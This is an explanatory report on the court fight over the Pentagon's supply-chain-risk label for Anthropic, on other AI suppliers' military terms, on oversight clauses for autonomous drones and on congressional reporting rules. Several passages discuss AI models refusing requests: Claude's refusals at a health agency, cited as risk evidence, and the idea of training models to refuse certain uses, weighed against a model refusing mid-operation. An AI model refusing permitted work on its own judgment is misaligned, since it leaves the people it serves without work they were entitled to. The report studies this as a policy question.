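Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*) and ruled almost completely in its favor on August 27. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer claimed that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on a national security system. Its remaining claim was that it "cannot trust Anthropic", partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the procurement law in question. She also stressed that the department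 is free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that somebody may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the law requires bad intent. The majority disagreed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), and asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable. The majority cited the refusals at the health agency and evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought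 the law required malice.

Much of the conflict between the two rulings comes from their different statutes, but the courts also read the same events differently. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had caused the punishment. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and attributed the label to the failed negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm also noted that the majority found it sufficient for the label that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. By that test, any company that trains and maintains a model for the Pentagon could be a supply-chain risk. The department could answer that only Anthropic had refused its terms.

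Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the petition. They argued that Hegseth had announced the label four days before he made the formal finding, so the reasons came after the decision (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

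Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The label stays in effect until it rules, and in the meantime contractors may have to report Anthropic products in their government work and remove them if the department tells them to.

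Michael said in November that a federal appeals court had "confirmed" that Anthropic is a risk. The court had ruled that Hegseth's finding was reasonable under one law, which is a lower standard than confirming the risk itself. When asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said that it didn't for "war activities" or supply-chain activities, which doesn't rule out other uses. The department has remained interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities.

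### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced in March that its models would effectively replace Claude on classified networks. On May 1 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements. The Associated Press report carried by Newsmax lists seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) also lists Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data, and their stated aims include supporting decisions in "complex operational environments". Michael said depending on one company would have been irresponsible.

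The public knows little about the terms, and much of that comes from one side or from an anonymous source.

| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | Limit on surveillance | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, military terms before the break | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Both sides, in court |
| OpenAI, agreement of March 2026 | Its technology may not direct autonomous weapons | Assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted | OpenAI |
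| One unnamed company, May 2026 | Human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously | Use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties | One anonymous person, to the Associated Press |
| The other companies, May 2026 | None reported | None reported | No one |

It seems odd that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its limits and then signed agreements with similar ones. The clauses in the later agreements may only restate what law and policy already require, in which case they would fit within "any lawful use". For example, a ban on directing autonomous weapons "where policy requires human control" would cover less if the department relaxed its policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the policy changed. The department may also have been more flexible with companies that hadn't argued with it in public. The full contracts would show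 which explanation is right.

Nvidia and Reflection make open models, which a customer can copy and run on its own computers. After delivery, the maker can't withdraw or change them remotely, so any limit on their use depends even more on the customer's good faith.

### What an oversight clause can enforce

The reported clause requires human oversight but, as far as is publicly known, not approval of each action. Suppose one officer watches twelve armed drones, and every two minutes the software on each makes a decision that needs attention. A decision then arises every ten seconds, so if the officer spends 30 seconds on a doubtful picture, three more go by. The department could still say it had complied, because the officer was present and could have stopped any drone. A clause that barred each drone from firing until the officer had confirmed the picture would slow the drones down, but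 investigators could later check compliance.

The clause also concerns *missions* in which AI acts with some autonomy, so it may not cover an agent at a headquarters that discards most of the options before the commander sees them.

A supplier can't easily find out about a breach of its contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, and the company couldn't directly see how the military used the model. The version for national security users included software that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the software couldn't block anything.

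Limits written into a contract are hard to enforce. A company could instead train its model to refuse certain uses, which would work without anyone watching. But the D.C. Circuit counted refusals among the evidence that Anthropic was a risk, so a supplier that did this could be banned. The 17 former officials warned that companies would stop building safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could get them labeled a risk. They are right about the incentive, although the Pentagon's fear that a model will refuse in the middle of an operation is also reasonable. The Pentagon and its suppliers could reduce the problem by testing together, before deployment, what a model will refuse.

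A company that did learn of a breach could complain, decline to renew or go to court, where much of the evidence would be classified. A written clause still has some value, because military lawyers can cite it when a commander asks for something it forbids, and the department needs the company's agreement to change it, unlike a directive. A better clause would identify the step that needs a person's approval, require the system to record who approved it and what that person saw, and let the Pentagon's inspector general read the records. The supplier then wouldn't need to see any operations.

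### What Congress requires

The annual defense authorization acts, which set military policy, mostly require the Pentagon to report. The fiscal 2024 act requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

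These provisions have the same gap as the directive. The duty to report changes to the directive doesn't extend to targeting doctrine, so it didn't apply to the new doctrine chapter of April 2026. The yearly reports needn't mention an agent that ranks targets, because it isn't a lethal autonomous weapon. Even the nuclear provision protects only the last step and doesn't rule out software that prepares the options.

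The next act could change who answers for autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and its planners, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to him. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin work by October 1, 2027, and that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to it if Congress doesn't act. One four-star commander would be responsible for drone efforts now scattered among the services, which would make it easier to know whom to question. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The officials who want the weapons in service quickly would then also judge whether they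 work. The new command's mission concerns unmanned systems and doesn't appear to include planning agents.

### What the public can still learn

Directive 3000.09 is public. The newest public edition of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018, although earlier updates sometimes came out through freedom-of-information requests. The lawsuits have revealed more about contract terms than the Pentagon has, and have made public passages from the emails between Amodei and Michael.

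It has become harder to find out who runs the Pentagon's renamed AI office. Its website lists only two names, and the organization chart in the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room dates from February 2025, before the office got its new name and current head. In November, Vincent asked the Pentagon for an updated list of the office's leaders and didn't get one.

The Pentagon also wouldn't tell Vincent who directed Maven. It had appointed Army Col. Molly Solsbury to the post by early August, but an anonymous source said in late November that she no longer held it. If so, she left within about four months, a period that included the September deadline for making Maven a permanent program. Savan Kong, formerly the department's first chief experience officer, said that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail". The source said several senior jobs in the new office were empty.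 The department could have told Vincent if the post was vacant, even though a new office needs time to fill its jobs.
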